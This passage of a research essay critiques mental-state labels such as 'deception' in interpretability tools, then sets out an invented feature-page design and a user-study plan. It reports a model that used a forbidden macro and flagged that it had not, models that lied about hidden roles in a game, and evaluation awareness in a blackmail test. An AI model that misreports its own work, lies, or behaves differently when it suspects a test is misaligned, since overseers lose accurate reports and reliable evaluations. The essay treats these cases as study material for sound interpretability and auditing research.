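| The model's own intention to deceive | A misleading answer the model is about to give | The model's honest mistakes, its fiction and its accurate summaries of other people's lies |

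The seller's knowledge matters because a feature that only detects contradictions would be active in both versions of the car example. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions of deceiving, which is intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, and lying, which is asserting something one doesn't believe. Jokes, role play and honest errors can therefore be false without being lies, and a person can deceive by leaving something out. Neither a false answer from a model nor an active "deception" feature is enough to establish deception.

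Even activity during a misleading answer is ambiguous, because the model might represent that its answer is misleading without having aimed to mislead anyone. A better test, following the definition, is whether the model's behaviour depends on what the listener already knows, as it should if the goal is a false belief. For example, a model that is trying to hide the accident from a buyer should change its approach when the buyer has the repair record, while a model that has only learned to produce reassuring sentences about cars might not.

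An auditor could also suppress the feature and see whether the model becomes honest, but fewer false answers could be a side effect of the suppression. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a similar problem in experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region stopped the birds singing, while permanent damage to it caused only temporary problems. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions too. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting what should change and what should stay the same. With the feature suppressed, the model should disclose the accident but still be able to write a story about a dishonest car dealer.

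One published case shows how hard it is to judge whether mental-state wording is justified. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged tool's answer of 492 and reported 491. The system prompt had described the tool's output as hidden from the user, so the model had an opportunity to mislead. NLA descriptions mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer but not at the tokens before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. This reading is sensible, but the absence of deception from the earlier descriptions is weak evidence for it, because descriptions next to an explicit mention of the test in the blackmail test also did not mention the test.

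A mechanism that conceals information isn't necessarily dangerous. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that a tool might flag as "deceptive". One hides a capacity to write malware from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a possible diagnosis and sends a user with chest pain to emergency care. An auditor would want to remove only the first. A label such as "withholds home addresses" would be more accurate and more useful than "deception".

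### "Believed, but did not say"

The opening summary of the NLA paper refers to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that "the model's true belief is unobservable". The two statements are compatible in principle, because scientists often have good evidence for things they can't observe directly. The researchers also ran indirect tests, described earlier, in which references to testing rose and fell as expected.

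Those tests compared groups of transcripts, but the summary makes a claim about particular cases. The researchers describe their measure as directional and uncalibrated. A higher count in one condition doesn't establish that Claude believed it was being tested in any one conversation, especially since the NLA's output often includes made-up details.

The researchers use the more careful term "NLA-measured awareness" in most of their analysis. It names the method, and readers can look up the rule behind it, which requires only one reference to a test in 50 descriptions. "Believed" states the conclusion that the measurement was meant to support, without mentioning the measurement.

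The mental-state wording of the descriptions comes largely from the summaries used in the first training, so it isn't independent evidence for that conclusion either. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt for those summaries "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

Anthropic's announcement uses stronger wording for the same findings. In the subtitle, Anthropic promises to turn "Claude's thoughts into text". Anthropic admits that nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes, but this still assumes that "thoughts" is the right word. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a flag to its program stating that it had not used one. In the paper, the NLA's descriptions "suggest" that the model was reasoning about a grader, while in the announcement, NLAs "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection.

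The announcement also uses careful wording, such as "signs of evaluation awareness", and warns that false claims could extend to the model's reasoning. That warning comes near the end, long after a caption stating that an NLA description "reveals its suspicions". The announcement omits the rule about 50 descriptions and the warning that the measure is uncalibrated, so readers cannot interpret the statement that Claude "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems". A caption could instead read, "On 26% of problems, at least one of 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test." This is only slightly longer, and it would remain true even if the NLA were responding to the format of the benchmark.

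### Avoiding mental terms

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. A researcher who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood.

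Feature labels are open to the same criticism, and SAEs already give each feature a neutral name, its number. Good evidence for the label "deception" should persuade an auditor who knows the feature only by its number and sees what activates it and what happens without it. If only people who have seen the label are persuaded, the label is persuading them rather than the evidence. The problem may be worse than it was for McDermott's colleagues, because a language model writes the labels after reading passages full of human emotions and motives.

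The researcher Murray Shanahan gives another reason for restraint. People use "believes" for creatures that share their world, can find out that they were wrong and can change their minds. A bare language model predicts how text continues, so it may produce the sentence a believer would without having the abilities that make the word appropriate for people. A researcher who says that the model "believes" something implies that it has those abilities, even without intending to.

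Defenders of this position can still accept evidence that mental-state wording is justified. McDermott's test requires a result that persuades people without the suggestive name. For Shanahan, the relevant evidence would come from a system that checks its claims against the world and revises them when they are wrong. A model that runs code and corrects its later answers when the output contradicts its prediction comes closer to this than one that only continues a prompt.

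A drawback of this position is that neutral descriptions can be long and can hide a useful pattern. "Direction 412 lowers the rate of disclosure when the prompt states that the reader lacks the record" is accurate, but an auditor reading hundreds of such sentences would soon want a shorter name.

### Using mental terms with a stated test

Describing a system in mental terms can also be the best way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which one treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals for as long as the predictions succeed. Someone playing against a chess computer does better by assuming that it wants to win than by following its circuits. On this view, "the model recognises tests" is justified if it predicts behaviour in new situations where a list of trigger words would fail.

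Interpretability adds a requirement, because good predictions of behaviour leave open what is happening inside. Two philosophers, Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, propose four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief. For a model's recognition of tests, they would require roughly the following:

- *Accuracy.* The representation is present in tests and absent in ordinary use.
- *Coherence.* It fits with related representations. A model that represents the blackmail scenario as a test should also represent the engineer as fictional.
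- *Uniformity.* It works across many kinds of test, not only benchmarks with a familiar format.
- *Use.* The model's behaviour depends on it.

The NLA results are evidence about accuracy and, to a lesser extent, uniformity. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is evidence about use, since subtracting a direction associated with tests increased bad behaviour, but it involved a different model and method. Williams and colleagues stress that such criteria are met by degrees, so this kind of evidence can make "belief-like" more or less apt without settling whether the term is justified. They also point out that believing a house is on fire differs from intending to set it on fire. A feature that represents only the proposition wouldn't distinguish the belief from the intention.

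Research on introspection shows how a stated test can improve a mental term. The meaning of "introspection" narrowed at each step, and each version could have been shown not to apply. Early studies called models introspective if their reports about themselves were accurate, but philosophers pointed out that a model could get these right from general knowledge about language models. A later study set a harder test, in which the model had to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Another study found that a model could detect that researchers had altered its activations. Two philosophers then argued that this showed the model could detect that something had changed, but not that it had direct access to the content of the change.

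Defenders of functional terms would accept a term if it led to successful predictions and if interventions changed behaviour in the way the term implies. They would drop it if a simpler account, such as sensitivity to benchmark formatting, predicted the results equally well. This approach suits a research report better than a small display, because the definition has to appear with the word. A product user who sees "believes" on a coloured bar will take the word in its everyday sense, and a definition that appears only on hover won't prevent this.

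### Denial needs evidence too

A notice in the interface that the model "has no beliefs, intentions or feelings" would also be a claim about the model, and no probe or feature page has established it. Williams and colleagues say that whether frontier models have beliefs and intentions is highly controversial. Freire and colleagues mostly warn about the risks of anthropomorphism, but they also reject the idea that every psychological description of an AI system must be mistaken. They recommend judging each capacity separately.

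One argument against flatly denying that models have mental states is that an auditor who is sure they can't intend anything may dismiss evidence of planning as a figure of speech. "It only predicts the next word" describes the output step but doesn't settle what the network computes to get there. Whether people see a mind in something may also affect whether they give it moral consideration, so wrongly denying a mind could matter, as could wrongly attributing one.

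The usual reply is that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that a machine has a mind. That is a good reason not to print "the model is afraid", but it doesn't justify printing "the model is not afraid". Failing to find something is evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found it if it were there. Hou and colleagues included the articles about dangers for this reason. If none of their texts had changed opinions, their finding that wording had little or no effect would have meant much less.

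A claim that a model lacks a mental state should meet the same standard. "The model did not recognise this test" would need a method that reliably detects recognition in cases where researchers know it is present. The NLA method missed some of those cases in the blackmail test. "The model does not intend to deceive" would need evidence that the model's false answers stay the same whatever the listener knows, or that they come from an error the model can't detect.

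Psychologists who study how people perceive minds separate agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain and pleasure. The tests above concern agency and belief. There is no agreed test for experience in a language model, so a feature page has no result to report for or against it. For a feature labelled "fear", the page can show which text activates the feature and what changed when researchers suppressed it. If users ask whether the model feels anything, "We can't tell from these measurements" is a more accurate reply than "No".

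## A worked design for a feature page

A sample page for one feature can show how the recommendations so far fit together and where they conflict. The feature is number 8,203 in a dictionary of 32,768 features for layer 20 of a language model called Larch 7B. Everything on the page is invented, including the model, the feature, the passages, the dates and the numbers.

### The page before and after revision

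The original page puts the label in the heading:

> Feature 8,203: deception
>
> Detects when the model is being deceptive.
>
> Label score: 88
>
> Strongest passages: "He lied to the board about the missing money." "She kept the letters hidden from her husband."
>
> Promotes: "secret", "lied", "hidden"

The first screen of the revised page reads:

> **Feature 8,203**<br>
> **Measured:** active on 140 of 200 passages about deception and 20 of 200 other passages, a difference of 60 percentage points (95% interval: 52 to 68). The best feature in a random network reached 38 points.<br>
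> **Working label:** secrets and withheld information. This label does not fit 75 of 200 passages that activate the feature, such as "The cellar door stays locked in winter."<br>
> **Rival label:** deception. The feature was active on 66 of 100 passages about secrets kept honestly and 18 of 100 about lies that do not mention secrecy.<br>
> **Evidence level:** correlation. Suppressing the feature did not clearly change how often the model gave false answers (31 of 50 prompts before, 29 after).<br>
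> **Inactivity:** the feature was inactive during 27 of the 31 false answers, so inactivity does not mean that an answer is true.<br>
> **Not tested:** languages other than English, conversations of more than 2,000 tokens. These measurements cannot show whether the model intends to mislead anyone.

The label changed because most of the 200 deception passages also mentioned a secret, so the original test couldn't separate deception from secrecy. The 200 new passages contain either honest secrets or lies that don't mention secrecy. A feature that tracks secrecy should be active on the honest secrets and inactive on the lies, which was the result for 148 passages. A feature that tracks deception should do the reverse, which was the result for the other 52.

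If suppressing the feature changed six answers from false to true and four from true to false, the 95% interval would run from an increase in false answers of about 8 points to a fall of about 16. The page can accurately say that the rate of false answers "did not clearly change", but saying that suppression "has no effect" would claim too much. The result also doesn't raise the evidence level, so the label keeps the verb "active on".

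Real features have behaved similarly. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, placed language models in a game where a player with a hidden role could win by lying about it. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most lies, but one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, suppressing features with deception-related labels did not stop the lying. The samples were small, and a feature for real dishonesty might reasonably be inactive when a lie is a move in a game. But the same features were inactive in some examples of simulated insider trading.

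A feature with a secrecy label can still be relevant to deception. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes a network of ten features linked to deceptive behaviour. The two with the most connections were labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Steering these two together had a significant effect in both directions, which was true of none of the 28 pairs among the other eight features. An auditor should therefore keep testing feature 8,203 under its new label.

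### Weak activations, counterexamples and silence

To measure how well the working label fits, the tool sorts the passages that activate the feature by strength, divides them into four equal groups and samples 50 from each. The label fits 46 of the 50 passages from the strongest group, 38 and 27 from the next two, and 14 from the weakest. If the page showed only the strongest group, the label would appear to fit 92% of the time, when the overall figure is about 62%.

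The choice of passages also matters for writing labels. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, a label based on the whole range of activation strengths scored 0.95 in fuzzing, and one based on the strongest passages scored 0.80. In another example, the label based on the strongest passages scored higher, 0.89 to 0.57. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the range. Its tests include passages in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active, and two language models each test the labels the other wrote. A feature page could adopt this selection of passages and both testing practices.

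The tool can also look for counterexamples by writing new text that fits the label and checking whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that Neuronpedia's label for one feature described web development instructions, but text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature. Another feature was labeled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it actually activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. These are two selected cases, so they don't show how often labels fail this check.

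Some failures come from the feature rather than the label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares labels from three language models, scores them in three ways and helps a researcher decide what went wrong. The label may have missed a shared spelling, as with "coffee" and "coffin", or a shared context. Or the feature may have no coherent pattern, in which case a new label won't help. The tool treats agreement between labels as a sign of reliability, although Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling models may share biases.

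A feature can also be inactive on text that resembles its own examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, without its label, and asked for ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages. People judged 62 of the passages that had failed to activate their feature and found 79% indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real examples.

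One known reason a feature misses relevant text is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in its place. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive on algebra because an algebra feature is active instead. Lan and colleagues recommend measuring how many relevant cases a feature misses, then using an intervention to check whether absorption explains the misses. The page should therefore never report a concept as "absent" just because it found no activity. It can also show, one click away, how often the feature responded to new passages similar to its examples, such as 13 of 20.

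The page also shows the unexplained share in two parts. The first screen shows how often the label doesn't fit. A screen behind it shows the dictionary's reconstruction error, say 22% of the variance, which would be the same on all 32,768 feature pages.

### The provenance record

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, offers a vocabulary for recording how somebody produced a piece of data. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a label. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. The record for feature 8,203 could look like this:

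| Field | PROV type | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Entity | Larch 7B, version 2.1, with a link to the exact file |
| Layer | Detail of the measurement | Input to layer 20 |
| Dictionary | Entity | Larch SAE, version 3, 32,768 features |
| Dataset | Entity | English web text, version 4, 24,000 passages of 128 tokens |
| Measurement | Activity | 1 June 2026, with software version and random seed |
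| Labelling method and settings | Plan (a kind of entity) | Ten strongest passages, five from each quarter of the range, full prompt |
| Labelling | Activity | 9 November 2026, 14:05 to 14:06 |
| Labeller | Agent | Named language model and version, run on behalf of the tool's team |
| Label | Entity | "Secrets and withheld information" |
| Label history | Entities and activities | "Deception", 2 June to 9 November 2026; withdrawn after the test with honest secrets |
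| Interventions run | Activities | Suppressed on 50 prompts, 12 November 2026, with strength, outputs and side effects |

The model under study is an entity here, and the labelling model is an agent. Under PROV, a team shares responsibility for software that acts on its behalf, so a reader who finds a mistake knows whom to contact. The model, the dictionary and the feature's number together identify the feature. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) defines features the same way and treats labels as brief aids to the reader rather than definitive names.

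PROV also discourages overstating which inputs a result derives from. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, a labelling model may receive 30 passages and base its label on three, so the record should read "received 30 passages", not "based on 30 passages".

The old label stays in the record because other pages, attribution graphs and papers may still use it. If the record links each graph to its labels, the tool can find and mark every graph that still uses "deception".

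The dataset and the sample matter more than one might expect. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured the reliability of label scores as

reliability = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within each feature)

A reliability of 1 means that each feature keeps the same score when someone repeats the test. For detection scores on two models, reliability was 0.75 and 0.85 when the researchers changed the labelling model, but only 0.18 and 0.07 when they just drew different passages from the same dataset. For fuzzing scores, it never exceeded 0.35 under any change they tried. Reliability is also low when features hardly differ from one another, so these figures don't mean that every score is random. But with three of the four scoring methods, lists of the ten or twenty highest-scoring features from different draws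 overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

The revised page therefore replaces the single score of 88 with the range of scores from five draws, such as 71 to 86, and moves that range off the first screen. The tool also shouldn't let users rank features by label score. The record has room for the five items that van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting: the dataset, the method of selecting passages, the number of draws, the labelling model and at least one measure of stability.

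The tool should fill in the record automatically, because people rarely do it by hand. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected published test results for AI models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Their cards mark missing settings, and a feature page should likewise print "not recorded" rather than hide the field.

### What goes on the first screen

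The first screen should contain whatever could change a reader's decision. Details needed to repeat or extend the work can be a click away: the full record, the four groups of passages, the repeated scores, the suppression outputs and the promoted words. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* makes a similar division. Its cards show each feature's description, score and contribution to the verdict, and a longer description appears when the user hovers over a highlighted word.

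The cards in that 2026 paper also show how often each feature appeared in human-written and AI-written training text, a count that readers can understand without knowing the method.

Researchers need whole passages as well as snippets. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) asked five PhD students to explore a model with their feature tool, and several wanted to read the full text behind each example. A snippet pasted into the tool's test box could also give a different activation, because the original activation depended on the surrounding words. On the revised page, clicking a passage opens its full text in the test box for editing.

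Other readers need less detail. Evaluation Cards open in a plain-language summary, and researchers can switch to a detailed view of the same records. The summary has three fixed notes, which an auditor's view of feature 8,203 could fill in like this:

> This measures how often one internal feature responds to text about secrets. The main caveat is that the feature was inactive during most false answers. The measurement is intended for choosing what to test next.

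The policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways, and comments on the cards were generally positive. The team has not yet run a systematic usability study.

It is probably best not to show this feature to product users. Suppose it was active during 4 of the 31 false answers (13%) and 3 of the 19 true ones (16%). A coloured bar beside an answer would then give no useful information about whether the answer was true, however careful the caption.

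### How much evidence supports each element

The table separates evidence that a problem exists from evidence that displaying it helps readers, because the first doesn't establish the second. "Judgement alone" marks elements whose benefit to readers nobody has tested.

| Element | Evidence of the problem | Evidence that showing it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement apart from interpretation | Ronge and colleagues found wrong labels on features with real, repeatable activity | Fygenson and colleagues: people used both kinds of uncertainty in forecasts, but accuracy was not tested |
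| Interval | van der Ben and colleagues: scores change with the sample | Mixed results from forecasts and games |
| Null baseline | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Heap and colleagues | Judgement alone |
| Weak activations and counterexamples | Paulo and colleagues; *SAEExplainer* | Ki and colleagues: comparing two texts helped people judge translations |
| Rival label | DeLeeuw and colleagues | Mixed: a list of alternatives made judgements worse in He and colleagues' experiment |
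| Share left unexplained | Leask and colleagues: small dictionaries miss information | Judgement alone |
| Evidence level that limits wording | Joshi and colleagues: strong wording is common | Judgement alone |
| "Not tested" line | Lin and Liu: papers rarely state their assumptions | Łajewska and Balog: notes on weaknesses helped in a small study |
| "No activity found" | Tian and colleagues | Judgement alone |
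| Provenance record | van der Ben and colleagues | Source links helped people judge AI answers, but few people clicked |
| Label history | The cat-and-car neuron's new label | Judgement alone |
| Division between first screen and details | Reuel and colleagues' interviews | Judgement alone |

The result against listing alternatives is a reason to show a rival label only with a test that separates it from the working label.

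### Clutter, computing costs and ignored warnings

The revised first screen has about 160 words, compared with 36 on the original. That length is acceptable for a researcher studying one feature, but not for every node in a 50-node graph. Each node could keep just the prefix "active on" and a mark if its label is untested, with the rest on the feature's own page. Kim and colleagues divide their checks into stages because they expect people to struggle with several criteria at once. A feature page could similarly show the measurement first and the interpretation after it, though this would add a click for experienced users.

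Testing all 32,768 features thoroughly, with five draws of 200 passages each, would require nearly 33 million judgements by a language model. Testing one feature when somebody opens its page requires 1,000. The tool could run the checks that need little compute in advance and show "not run yet" for the others until a user asks for them.

Some checks take little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, bootstrap intervals can reuse stored activations, and several kinds of null baseline need at most one extra run of the model. One of these baselines randomly rotates the activations at the chosen layer, which preserves the distances between them but changes their directions. The random-network baseline on the revised page takes more compute because it needs its own dictionary, though every page for that layer can share that dictionary.

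Readers soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every page. The first screen should therefore show results specific to the feature, such as the 27 false answers without activity, and general cautions about sparse autoencoders should move to a linked guide. The sentence about intention, however, should stay on the page for features that have or once had a mental-state label. A feature for "pages" doesn't need it.

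### Letting users write their own interpretations

*Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) argues that people understand a text by working on it themselves, whereas an explanation places authority with the system and tends to discourage further questions. It proposes an approach based on medieval manuscripts, in which readers wrote comments, or glosses, in the margins and between the lines.

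In the proposed interface, a user chooses a token and follows it through the model's layers on a two-dimensional map. They can also compare several tokens and attach notes to a token at a particular layer. Benabdallah is developing a prototype with GPT-2 and a collection of different ways to draw the layers, partly to show that no single picture is correct. Workshops with scientists, teachers and artists are planned, but there are no results yet on what users learn.

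The proposal addresses a weakness of feature pages, which show readers a machine-generated guess before they can form their own, but a user's note is also a guess. The map reduces hundreds of numbers to two, so some of the apparent movement may come from that reduction.

A feature page could combine notes with tests. The reader would see passages from all four groups and write a label before seeing the working label. The tool would test both labels on 20 new passages and show where each failed. The record would list the reader as the agent responsible for the new label. Benabdallah might object that scoring a note brings back the closure the interface was meant to avoid, and a researcher who is still exploring may not want a score. The test should therefore be optional, and notes such as "I can't see what these passages share" should remain on the page without a test.

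### A test plan

An experiment could randomly assign people to one of four versions:

- no feature page;
- the original page;
- the original page with the provenance record added;
- the revised page.

The version with only the record added would show whether technical detail raises confidence by itself. Each person would see eight real features from a pool of 40. For each feature, they would predict whether suppressing it changes the model's answer to each of five new prompts. The researchers would run the model beforehand and choose prompts so that the right answer is "yes" half the time. People without a page would see only the prompt, the model's normal answer and the feature's number.

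Four of the eight features would have correct labels. Two would have wrong labels that the evidence on the revised page contradicts, for example with a counterexample. The last two would have wrong labels that pass every check on the page because the test passages miss the fault. Careful readers should catch the first kind of error but can't catch the second, so if the revised page raised their confidence in the undetectable wrong labels, the extra tests would have created a false sense of rigour. Each feature would appear with its correct label for some participants and a wrong one for others, and the researchers would reveal the errors at the end.

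For accuracy, Barez and colleagues propose

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people got 52% of predictions right without a page, 58% with the original page and 64% with the revised one, the original's utility would be 6 points and the revised page's would be 12. (These figures are also invented.) Participants would state a probability for each prediction, so the researchers could calculate their overconfidence and Brier score. The researchers should report results for sound and wrong labels separately, since a page that makes people doubt everything could appear to help when the label is wrong.

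To measure unsupported claims about the model's mental states, participants would be asked to write two sentences telling a colleague what each feature shows. They must do this before seeing any question that mentions lying or intention, because such questions could suggest the answer. Two raters who don't know which page a person saw would mark claims that the model has a mental state, such as "it knows it is lying", and claims that it lacks one, such as "it isn't trying to deceive anyone". Either kind of claim counts as unsupported if the page has no evidence for it.

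The number of participants for each version is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of people's accuracy and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. If s is 11 points and d is 5, each version needs about 76 people, or 304 in total. Comparing confidence in the wrong labels alone would take more, because each person sees only four.

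It would be hard to recruit that many interpretability researchers, so each could use several versions of the page, with different features on each. This removes differences in skill from the comparison. But someone who has seen the revised page may read the original more sceptically, so the experimenters should vary the order and also compare first attempts separately. Product users need a different task, in which they decide whether to rely on a chatbot's answer with or without a display beside it.

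The tool should also record which details people open and how long they spend on them. If the revised page improves predictions, further experiments can remove one element at a time, starting with those justified only by judgement.
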